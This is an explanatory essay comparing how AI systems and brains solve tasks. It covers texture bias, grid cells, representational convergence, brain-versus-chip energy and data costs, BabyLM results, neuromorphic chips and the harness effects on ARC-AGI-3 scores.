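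Accurate image-recognition networks can rely on different evidence than people do. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) tested a standard network on a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People mostly go by shape in such cases. The network ranked "Indian elephant" first, at 63.9%, followed by a lemur and a black swan. The same network learned to go by shape when its training pictures had misleading textures, so the bias came from the training pictures, not the design. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the texture bias, using tests that suppress particular features of the pictures. Even if the original diagnosis was too simple, the example shows that two systems can agree on ordinary photographs but disagree when cues that normally go together conflict.

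Linsley and colleagues compared the parts of a picture that people and many neural networks use to recognise an object. In an online game, people marked the parts they thought mattered, and the researchers calculated which parts most influenced each network's answer. The network that best matched people had been trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to its pictures, and it captured about half of the variation in the maps made from people's marks. More accurate networks matched people less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

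The contravariance principle applies only when two systems face the same task, and some solutions that work on a collection of photographs would not work in the world. For example, a watermark can help a network classify photographs from the internet, but it would not help a monkey find fruit. Linsley and colleagues restored much of the resemblance by training networks to use the parts of a picture that people had marked, which also improved the match with IT cortex. The networks could therefore learn more human-like strategies, but ordinary training did not favor them.

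Höfling and colleagues suggest another reason why resemblance rises at first and then levels off. Natural images have strong regularities, such as smooth surfaces broken by edges, and any system that adapts to them will pick up similar general-purpose features. Brains and networks could share these features but use them differently to identify objects.

### Do navigation networks grow grid cells?

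A *grid cell* in a rat's brain fires whenever the animal reaches any of a set of points that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Grid cells come in groups called modules, each with its own spacing, and the cells in a module have the same pattern shifted by different amounts. Grid cells help an animal to *path-integrate*, or track its position by adding up its movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room.

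In 2018 two teams reported that networks trained to navigate had developed units resembling the brain's grid cells, apparently without anyone building them in. This looked like strong evidence that learning to navigate leads networks to the brain's solution. Four years later, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to track their position from their own movement in a simulated square room 2.2 metres wide. Most learned to estimate their position to within 10 centimetres, but very few developed anything like grid cells, even though a network needed only one grid-like unit to be counted.

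Whether a network developed grids depended on the form in which it had to output its position. Grids did not appear when the outputs were coordinates or resembled *place cells*, which are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. They appeared when each output had a peak of activity surrounded by a ring of suppression, with carefully chosen widths, but real place cells have no such ring. The programmer's choice of width also set the spacing of the grid, and the networks produced only one module, whereas a rat has several. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that these networks would almost certainly not have predicted grid cells if biologists hadn't already discovered them.

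Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, accept much of this criticism but draw a more hopeful conclusion from the research as a whole. They argue that grids like a rat's are the best solution for a system that must simultaneously track its position from its own movements, distinguish many positions with few neurons, and keep firing rates low and never negative.

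The shortage of neurons matters because some codes can represent far more positions than others with the same number of neurons. Twenty on-off neurons can represent only 20 places if each neuron stands for one place, but up to 2²⁰, or about a million, if each place has its own combination of active neurons. With arbitrary combinations, though, the brain would have to learn separately what a step north does to each one. Grid modules avoid this problem because all the cells in a module share one pattern, so the active cell and the direction of the step determine which cell should fire next, wherever the animal is. When neurons are plentiful, grid cells lose their advantage and simple place cells become the best code.

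A system therefore doesn't need grid cells for path integration. An ordinary computer can do it by storing two coordinates and adding each movement to them, because it doesn't have to spread a position over a limited number of noisy cells. The convergence comes from the task combined with the brain's constraints, so a machine without those constraints can solve the task differently.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

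Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim in 2024. They proposed that as AI models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some models learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

A typical test uses 1,024 pictures with captions. Researchers give the pictures to an image model and the captions to a language model, then find each item's ten nearest neighbours inside each model. If a lighthouse shares three of its ten neighbours across the two models, the overlap for that item is 30%. Unrelated models would overlap by about 1% (10 ÷ 1,023). Huh and colleagues found that better language models matched image models more closely, both in these neighbourhoods and in measures that compare the whole arrangement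 of items.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that size alone can raise similarity scores. Larger models describe each item with more numbers, and when there are many numbers and few items, even unrelated models look alike on measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. Larger models also tend to have more layers. Researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and two models with 24 layers each have 576 pairs, any of which could match well by chance.

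To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer corresponded, and recorded how high the scores still went. They then calculated

corrected score = (observed score − chance threshold) ÷ (1 − chance threshold)

where the threshold is a level that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. An observed score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction removed most of the apparent trend in the whole-arrangement measures. For the most common of these, *centred kernel alignment*, the correlation with a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Capable models increasingly give an item the same neighbours, but they don't place those neighbours at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

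The stronger claim may still be true. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for the choice of the best match among many layers can itself remove a real trend. Researchers disagree even more about what the models are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on the target, while *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation.

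Language models are a reason for caution. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured the similarity between them using centred kernel alignment, and found an average of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for models with random weights. On this measure, training made the models less alike. Much of their similarity must come from their shared transformer design, and the similarity that remained after training was strongest on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed.

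Even a perfect match between AI models would not show that they resemble brains. People choose which pictures to take and how to caption them, so models might converge on human habits of description as much as on reality. Brains also work under different physical limits, and the grid-cell results suggest that such limits can change which representation is best.

### A Turing test for the inside of a system

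A score of 0.6 means little unless we know how well one brain would do as a model of another. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose to make this comparison the standard. Their *NeuroAI Turing Test* works as follows:

1. Researchers choose a measure of similarity and use it to compare every pair of animals or people in the study.
2. They use the same measure to compare the model with each of those individuals.
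3. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of results and the model is not systematically further from the brains than they are from one another.

If one monkey's neurons predict another's with a score of 0.6, a model that also scores 0.6 passes. A model of a whole organism must also match the organism's behaviour, so a model with superhuman abilities would fail. It would also fail the embodied Turing test, which assesses only behaviour.

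By 2025 the best models reached about 90% of the animal-to-animal score on common tests of monkey IT cortex, and nearly as much in the visual cortex of mice. They were far behind in a part of the monkey's frontal cortex, and had not reached the human standard for hearing or language.

Feather and colleagues accept that the test can be too easy, because short or noisy recordings make brains look less alike, which lowers the standard for a model. Höfling and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared 47 image and video models with scans of ten people watching three-second clips. The best models matched or beat the person-to-person standard for linear predictivity in almost every visual region, and models with very different designs and training had nearly equal scores. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) had found much the same in monkeys, where the scores of markedly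 different networks had a standard deviation below 0.03. Because the measure gives such different networks similar scores, it can't show which of them works like a brain.

Höfling and colleagues therefore added a stricter requirement. Each visual region resembles some regions more than others, and this pattern varies little from person to person. A model layer that truly resembled the first visual area should match that area well and later areas less well, in the same proportions as the area itself does. Every model fell short of the human standard. The V-JEPA 2 video models, which had the best ordinary scores, did especially badly in most regions.

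### Was the brain's mechanism needed?

A network may have a brain-like feature that it doesn't use, so resemblance alone can't show that an ability depends on that feature. The direct test is to remove the feature and see whether the ability declines. Biologists have done this in mice, using a genetic change that disrupted grid cells but left other position-sensitive cells intact. The mice became worse at path integration, which means tracking their position from their own movements.

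Dorrell and Whittington describe studies of networks that had grid-like units but used other units for path integration. Those other units respond in parallel bands across the room, and the networks could still track their position without the grid units. The grids seem to have appeared because of how the modellers set up the training, and they contributed little to the ability they were supposed to explain. A researcher who compared only the patterns of activity would have concluded that the network and the rat navigate in the same way.

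A brain-like feature is more likely to be necessary when it appears across many designs that owe little to biology, and when nobody chose the training to produce it. Some features of early vision may meet this standard. Grid cells do not, although theorists working from the demands of navigation predicted that brains would use repeating patterns before anyone found them. They expected the patterns to be square, not triangular.

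A lack of resemblance can be more conclusive than a resemblance, because one counterexample is enough to show that a task doesn't require the brain's solution. The networks that path-integrate without grids show that the task doesn't require them, and the networks that match people on ImageNet while relying on different cues, such as watermarks, show that sorting photographs doesn't require human vision. Neither result extends beyond the conditions of the test. People also use sight to catch a ball, judge whether a branch will hold their weight and recognise a friend in fog, and the ImageNet results don't show whether those abilities require human vision.

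## What do the different routes cost in energy and data?

Even when a machine can do a task without copying the brain's solution, the brain may need less energy and data. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than most old-fashioned light bulbs, and a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model. The size of the difference depends on whether we count the energy and data for each learner or divide them among everyone who later uses what it learned.

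### How much computing does a brain do?

The usual unit for comparing a brain with a chip is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many operations per second would be enough to do everything a brain can do. The main estimate counts the signals that pass between neurons:

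1. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections.
2. An average neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals arrive at connections each second.
3. A computer needs 1 to 100 operations to model the effect of one signal.

Multiplying the lowest figures together, and then the highest, gives

10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ operations per second

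10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ operations per second

One operation, an addition, might be enough because a signal raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a certain amount. The extra factor of 100 allows for complications, such as computation in the branches that receive the signals. Many older estimates assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second. Carlsmith chose a much lower rate mainly because firing uses energy. By one calculation, if neurons fired an average of 1.8 times a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

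The range is wide because it comes from multiplying three uncertain figures. The number of connections and the firing rate are each uncertain by a factor of 10 and the cost of a signal by a factor of 100, so the highest result is 10,000 times the lowest. Neuroscientists can't narrow the range much because they can't reliably record all of a neuron's inputs together with its output in a living brain. Some other methods give estimates far outside the range. One, based on a detailed neural-network model of a single neuron, is 10²¹ operations per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

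These figures estimate how much computing would be enough to match the brain, not how much the brain "really" does. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a shorter summary, Carlsmith compares the method to studying a steel bridge to find out how many bricks would be enough to build another bridge. A better design might need fewer bricks.

Nvidia's H100, the chip used for many of the AI models of 2024 and 2025, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its usual precision. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, lists the chip's maximum power as 700 watts. If the brain also performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, one H100 matches its computing but uses 35 times the power. If the right figure for the brain is 10¹⁷, a machine would need 100 chips and 3,500 times the power. If it is 10¹³, a machine would need only a hundredth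 of a chip's capacity, or 7 watts, and the chip would be more efficient than the brain. So the brain probably uses less energy per operation, but this isn't certain.

Newer chips use less energy. According to The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), Nvidia's B300 uses about a quarter of the H100's energy per operation when it works with its least precise numbers. Those numbers are very coarse, but the brain's may be too, since one study estimated that a connection between neurons stores at least 4.7 bits. However, all these calculations assume that a chip never waits for data, while real chips often do and use power as they wait.

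### Twenty years of a brain and one training run

At 20 watts, a brain uses

0.02 kW × 24 hours × 365 days × 20 years ≈ 3,500 kWh

by the age of 20. Epoch AI estimates what it took to train Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, by starting from 246 million hours of H100 use:

246 million × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 million kWh

The factor of 2.03 covers the other equipment in the servers, and 1.2 covers cooling and electrical losses. The factor of 0.75 accounts for chips typically drawing less than their maximum power. The chip-hours come from vague public statements by xAI, so the total could be far from correct. If it is right, that much energy would power about 88,000 brains from birth to age 20.

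Both energy figures are incomplete. A brain needs a body, and a whole person runs on roughly 100 watts, so counting the whole body cuts the ratio to about 18,000. The Grok figure covers only the final training run. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that final runs made up less than a quarter of the computing that three AI companies used for research and development, and that much of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models. Later models have probably used more energy than Grok 4, since the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled each year.

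The gap in computation is probably much smaller than the gap in energy. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performs about 6 × 10²³ in 20 years. Ostrovsky estimates that a recent frontier training run used around 10²⁶ operations, about 160 times as many.

One training run serves every copy of a model. Grok 4's final training run used 310 million kWh, which is 0.31 watt-hours per reply if spread over a trillion replies. If Grok 4 did the work of more than 88,000 twenty-year-olds, that run would have used less energy per worker than their brains used in 20 years. But companies replace their models every few months, whereas a person can work for 40 years after 20 years of learning.

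### What does one answer cost?

Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A brain uses that much in 108 seconds. A person who takes longer than two minutes to write the same reply therefore uses more energy than the chatbot, even counting only the brain.

Agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, use far more energy. For The Climate Brink, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analyzed eight weeks of his own records from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. No AI company has published energy use per token, so Hausfather used three published methods to estimate it. They gave totals between 70 and 330 kWh, with a best estimate of 170 kWh.

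| | Energy | How long a 20-watt brain could run on it |
|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot reply | 0.6 Wh | 1.8 minutes |
| Average prompt to Hausfather's agent | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours |
| Hausfather's median agent session | 600 Wh | 30 hours |
| A brain's first 20 years | 3,500 kWh | 20 years |
| Final training run of Grok 4 | 310 million kWh | 1.8 million years |

Only 0.4% of the tokens were text that the agent wrote. About 96% came from the model rereading its context, which it does at every step, whereas a person doesn't have to review all their earlier work before typing each line. Engineers store the results of earlier processing to reduce this work, and Hausfather assumes that a stored token takes a tenth as much energy as a new one.

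A programmer's brain uses 160 watt-hours in an eight-hour day, and a 50-watt laptop uses another 400. The total of 560 watt-hours is close to the 600 used in Hausfather's median session, so an agent that finishes a day's work in one such session uses about as much energy as the programmer's brain and laptop. But Hausfather is an unusually heavy user. Simon Couch's *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026) used a similar method on shorter sessions and found a median of about 41 watt-hours, which is about what a brain uses in two hours.

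### Learning from a child's share of words

A learner's *sample efficiency* is the amount of experience it needs to reach a given level of skill. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that children handle grammar much as adults do by age five, when they have heard about 50 million words. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or perhaps 11 trillion words, which is more than 200,000 times as many.

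Since 2023, the BabyLM competition has challenged researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. In the first rounds, researchers could train a model on the same text any number of times. The organisers now limit this repetition. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the limits as a billion words of total exposure in the larger track and 100 million in the smaller, or ten passes through the text.

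The main test of grammar, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the keys on the table are mine" and "the keys on the table is mine". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score about 90%, and the majority answer of a group of 20 scores 96%. The best result Bazin and colleagues found came from GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. In the 2026 round, the best English score was 80.75% when *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) went online. The limit on repeated passes may explain part of the drop, since models in the 2024 round tended to do better with more passes.

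The models do much worse on the constructions that linguists care about most, even though their 86% score looks close to a person's. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front: "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" A learner who had heard only short sentences might decide the rule is to move the first "is", which gives "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Children learn the right rule, which depends on the sentence's structure rather than its word order. Models trained on transcripts of conversations with children leaned towards the word-order rule. In another study, models barely beat guessing on questions like this, and increasing their training data from 10 to 50 million words made little difference.

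Other abilities need even more text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some entries came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP but fell short of people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The organisers had hoped to run GLUE by giving the models instructions, but models trained on so little text can't reliably pick up a task from context. Earlier research found that the circuits for this form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Knowledge of the world is also weak. When *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared, the top score on one test of world knowledge in the larger 2026 track was 59.54%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

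Even the better scores slightly overstate how much the models can learn from limited text. A third of GPT-BERT's training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection generated by a much larger language model. The training text was short enough to meet the rules, but the larger model had been trained on a large part of the internet.

### What does a child have besides words?

Evolution gives a child a head start, though the genome is small, which limits how much knowledge it can pass on. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that this head start includes inborn constraints on grammar, since the sentences children hear would fit many grammars besides the right one. Language models have no such constraints, and some researchers took their fluency as proof that Chomsky was wrong. Bazin and colleagues point out that the BabyLM results don't support this conclusion, because models become reliably fluent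 only with far more text than any child hears. The results don't prove Chomsky right either, because a better general learning method might close the gap.

If we include evolution in the total energy and data a child needs, we should also include failed experiments in the machine's total. Engineers found the transformer and its settings by trying many designs, and most of the computing in research and development still goes to such experiments.

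A child also takes in much more than words. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre carries 10 bits a second, a child who is awake for 12 hours a day receives about 100 terabytes through one eye by the age of five, more than the 60 or so terabytes of text used to train Llama 3. But most of this visual data repeats what the eye received a moment before. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, so sight alone can't explain how children learn language from so few words.

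Adding pictures has so far done little for BabyLM's models. The 2025 round's separate track for training on images and text drew one entry, which scored below the organisers' own models. Charpentier and colleagues think the image data they supplied may have held entrants back. A captioned photograph is also a poor substitute for a parent who points at a dog, says its name and waits for an answer. Children learning English seem to gain much less from speech they overhear than from speech addressed to them. The source of the words hardly matters for models, though. A small one scored the same on BLiMP whether it learned from 4.3 million words of conversations with children or the same amount of Wikipedia.

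Repeated passes over the same data are harder to judge. A model that reads 100 million words ten times has had more practice than a child who heard them once, which Bazin and colleagues consider an important and neglected flaw in the comparison. In 2024 the organisers defended repeated passes on the grounds that people can keep learning from their memories. Brains replay recent experience during sleep, but nobody knows how many extra passes through a child's day this is equivalent to.

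### Ten thousand copies at once

A trained model can work on a problem in thousands of places at the same time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reports in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), and the computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The agents put in

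10,000 × 88 = 880,000 hours

which is 100 years of continuous work for one agent, or more than 400 years for a mathematician who works 2,000 hours a year.

If each attempt at a problem has a small chance *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have an 86% chance of producing at least one success. Copies of one model are not fully independent, because they share blind spots. They can partly make up for this by sharing what they find, so that the others build on a promising step or avoid a dead end.

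A single brain can't search like this, because nobody can copy what a mathematician knows into 10,000 other heads. Mathematicians as a group have always searched in parallel, but slowly, and they have to train a new generation every few decades. The method also needs a quick way to recognise success. A program can check a proof, so 9,999 failures use up only computing time. A robot with one shirt can't try 10,000 ways of folding it at once, except in simulation.

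OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster dispute who deserves the credit. Buckmaster says the company took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Who is right affects what we can conclude from the 88 hours, because 10,000 agents have much less to search if they start with a good idea.

The search probably used much less energy than the training. If every agent had kept one H100 busy throughout, which is only a guess, the run would have used about 1.1 million kWh, including cooling and other equipment. That is less than half a percent of the estimate for Grok 4, but about 64 times what 10,000 human brains would use in 88 hours.

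### Do brain-like chips cut the cost?

The brain saves energy partly because its neurons are silent most of the time. When an ordinary chip runs a neural network, a layer of 1,000 units that feeds another 1,000 requires a million multiplications at every step, even if most of the units are inactive. The chip also has to fetch the million weights from memory, which often takes more energy than the arithmetic.

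A *spiking* chip works more like a brain. Each artificial neuron keeps a running total of the signals it receives, and the total slowly leaks away. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse and resets to zero. The chip is *event-driven*, meaning a neuron does work only when a pulse arrives, and it stores the weights beside the neurons that use them. If 1% of the 1,000 units fire, the step takes 10,000 additions instead of a million multiplications.

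Spiking chips can save a great deal of energy on small tasks that suit their design. In *Real-time Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), Elvin Hajizada and colleagues at Intel used one to learn new objects from a few examples each. Each update took 0.05 millijoules, while the best alternative on a small conventional graphics chip took 281, about 5,600 times as much. This was also a form of continual learning, because the system added new objects without rehearsing the old ones. But it worked by comparing each object with stored examples, which takes far less computation than running a language model.

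The advantage is smaller for language models. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Steven Abreu and colleagues (2025) adapted to the same chip a 370-million-parameter model whose design avoids most of the usual multiplications. In preliminary results, it used half the energy of comparable transformers on a small graphics chip and ran up to three times as fast. According to The Climate Brink, the energy efficiency of ordinary AI chips has doubled about every two years since 2016, so a spiking chip with a twofold lead has to keep improving at that pace to stay ahead.

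Spiking chips keep memory beside each neuron, which takes up space, so a large network has to be spread over many chips. Intel's largest spiking computer, Hala Point, has 1,152 of them and draws up to 2,600 watts to run 128 billion connections, about a thousandth of the number in a human brain. Its neurons can run much faster than real ones, but that makes up for only part of the difference. Spiking networks are also harder to train, because the standard method relies on small changes in the weights having small effects, but a small change usually doesn't affect whether a neuron fires.

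Engineers can save computation by leaving parts of a network inactive, like silent neurons in a brain, without copying the pulses that neurons send. Many large language models divide some of their layers into sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. This avoids most of the computation in those layers and works on ordinary chips.

For a machine in a data centre, the brain's low power use isn't much of an advantage. An H100 with its share of cooling and other equipment draws about 1.3 kilowatts, which costs between 10 and 26 cents an hour at the electricity prices Epoch AI assumes. Low power use matters much more in a robot that has to carry its own battery. RAIBO2 used about 300 watts in total when running, and adding one H100 at full power would more than triple that.

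## What does success by a different route say about how close AI is to human level?

By late 2026, machines had beaten the best human runners over a half-marathon, professionals at table tennis, and everyone at some mathematics problems. We would expect a person who could do one of these things to be capable in many other ways. We should expect the same of a machine only to the extent that its result on one task predicts how well it would do on tasks it hasn't been tested on.

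### What does one result reveal?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has long warned against confusing *performance* with *competence*. Performance is what a system did on a particular test, while competence is the general ability that people take the test to show. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) blames this confusion for bad forecasts. In a 2017 essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he traces it to how we judge people. When we see a person do one task, we estimate how well they would do others. We do the same with machines, and Brooks says the estimate is usually "wildly overinflated".

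The 2017 essay gives the example of a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park. Someone who can describe the photograph can also tell you what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw one and whether it is edible. The captioning programs of the time could describe the photograph but could not answer any of these questions.

The inference works for people because their abilities go together, and tests rely on this. A British driving test takes about 40 minutes and doesn't check whether the candidate knows that a child may run after a ball, since practically every adult does. Examiners concentrate on what some candidates get wrong, so an exam designed for people can miss a gap that no person would have.

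A machine can do well on one test and badly on a closely related one. The ARC-AGI tests, run by the non-profit ARC Prize, are meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The third consists of small video games without instructions. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a model called Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, at 96.5% on the first version, 81.7% on the second and 2.55% on the third. A person who did that well on the grids would probably get further with the games.

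Brooks's own example is out of date, since any leading model of 2026 can describe the photograph and answer the questions. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers whether Anthropic's newest model counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and answers "almost". The model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but simple errors and invented facts are no longer the reason. Weaknesses like these are harder to notice by chance, which makes Brooks's warning more useful in one respect.

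### Failing for the wrong reason

Tests can also make a machine look worse than it is. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses "competence" in a narrower sense, taken from the linguist Noam Chomsky, to mean the knowledge inside a system. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the right form but has made a slip. Babies apparently know that things fall, because in psychologists' experiments they stare for longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. But their poor control of their hands can make them drop a favourite toy, as if they didn't know it would fall.

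Firestone wants comparisons of people and machines to allow for such obstacles, and draws three rules from research on image recognition:

- **Give the machine a person's limits.** Someone can make a network misread a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. This looked like a deep difference in how the two see, but human eyes blur fine detail before the brain receives it. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that still fooled them. The changes that made the networks take a cat for a dog also made people say "dog" when they saw the picture briefly.
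- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". They have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so they can't answer "some grey bars". Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, and the people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.
- **Fit the task to each side.** People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks past a certain size, when their accuracy collapses. The accuracy of networks fell gradually, but researchers had picked the patches to suit people. With patches picked to suit networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed too.

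A difference that remains after this treatment deserves more weight. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine image networks did no better than guessing, or barely better, although the task had only two possible answers and didn't depend on sharp eyesight. On one version, people needed six examples, while the best network learned almost nothing from a million. Ducklings can make similar judgements. Firestone reasonably took the networks' failure as a real limit of those networks, but it wasn't a limit of machines in general. Many ARC-AGI puzzles require noticing that shapes match, and models now solve nearly all of them.

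The human side of a comparison also needs checking. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a bias called *anthropofabulation*, in which researchers score other minds against an inflated idea of what people can do. Firestone adds that we often imagine skilled people working in good conditions and compare them with a machine working in awkward ones. A small child would probably score badly on the behavioural part of Brain-Score, the benchmark for brain-like networks, despite having a human brain.

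Brooks warns against overestimating AI and Firestone against underestimating it, and the same test can lead to both errors. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. As Brooks would predict, a reader who had seen its 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 would have expected a much higher score. But part of the failure had little to do with solving puzzles. The Decoder reports that the official test software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI ran the test with software that kept the reasoning and reported a score above the 30.16% that ARC Prize lists for Claude Opus 5.

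### Does the route matter if the job gets done?

For many purposes, the route doesn't matter. A client who receives a good floor plan has no reason to ask whether its designer imagined the rooms or multiplied matrices. A correct proof settles a mathematical question however it was found. The computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem did so even though it came from 10,000 copies of an AI, and no mathematician can work that way. A cyberattack is no less harmful to its victim because the attacking program lacks general intelligence.

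These cases set different standards, though. A program that succeeds in one attempt out of 20 would be useless for paid work, because someone would have to find and redo 19 bad pieces of work for every good one. But an attacker who can run it 100 times without being caught has a 99.4% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The attacker can also supply whatever help the program needs. A capability can therefore be dangerous well before it is reliable enough for paid work.

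The route matters again when predicting what a system will do in new conditions. Anyone who assumed that a network recognised objects, when it relied on watermarks, would make bad predictions about its results on new photographs.

Much of the disagreement about how close machines are to people comes from running two questions together:

- Can the system do the task with all the support it has?
- Can it do the task under the limits that an animal or a person faces?

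An employer usually needs to know only what support a machine needs, as long as that support will be available every day at an acceptable price. Someone who wants to know whether the machine has the same ability as an animal, or who plans to use it without its cameras and crew, has to ask about its limits.

No test can impose every biological limit on a machine, so the useful ones to impose are those that might explain its result. Ace, the table tennis robot, responds about 210 milliseconds sooner than an elite player, so its engineers could add a delay of that length in software. If Ace still beat professionals, it would have to be predicting shots from their movements, as people do. A heavy loss would show how much of its success came from speed.

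### ARC-AGI-3 with and without a memory

ARC-AGI-3 is useful here because its organisers changed the support that models received and published the results for both setups. Each game gives the player a board, a few controls and no explanation. The player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal and reach it. The levels build on one another. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%.

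A model's test results depend on its *harness*, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software around a model that sets its tools and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. In the standard harness, every model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. In the provider adapter, a model can also use memory features its developer designed. For OpenAI's models, these features preserve hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress a long history when it no longer fits.

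In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared the two at six settings for how much the model reasons. These are three of them:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory raised the model's score far more than extra reasoning did. The model scored higher at its lowest effort setting with the adapter than at its highest without it. The run at maximum effort cost about $17,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it, and in games that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. In the standard harness, the model seems to have spent much of its effort repeating work it had already done.

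GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. The choice of setup also affects how models rank. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, but in ARC Prize's main list it scores 97.72% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%.

Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. ARC Prize wants a neutral interface for comparing models with each other, and it also believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. For comparing models with people, the adapter looks fairer, because human players kept their memories from one move to the next. Under the standard harness, a model forgets everything after each turn except what it wrote down. Firestone's second rule suggests testing people under the same limit,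 with a different player making each move and knowing only the notes that earlier players had left. If these people also scored around 70%, the gap between the harnesses' scores would be little evidence of how models differ from us.

The adapter is also less like outside support than it may seem, because it comes with the model as part of the product. Still, the 100% result depends partly on the software that manages the memory, and a user who connects the same model to poor software won't match it.

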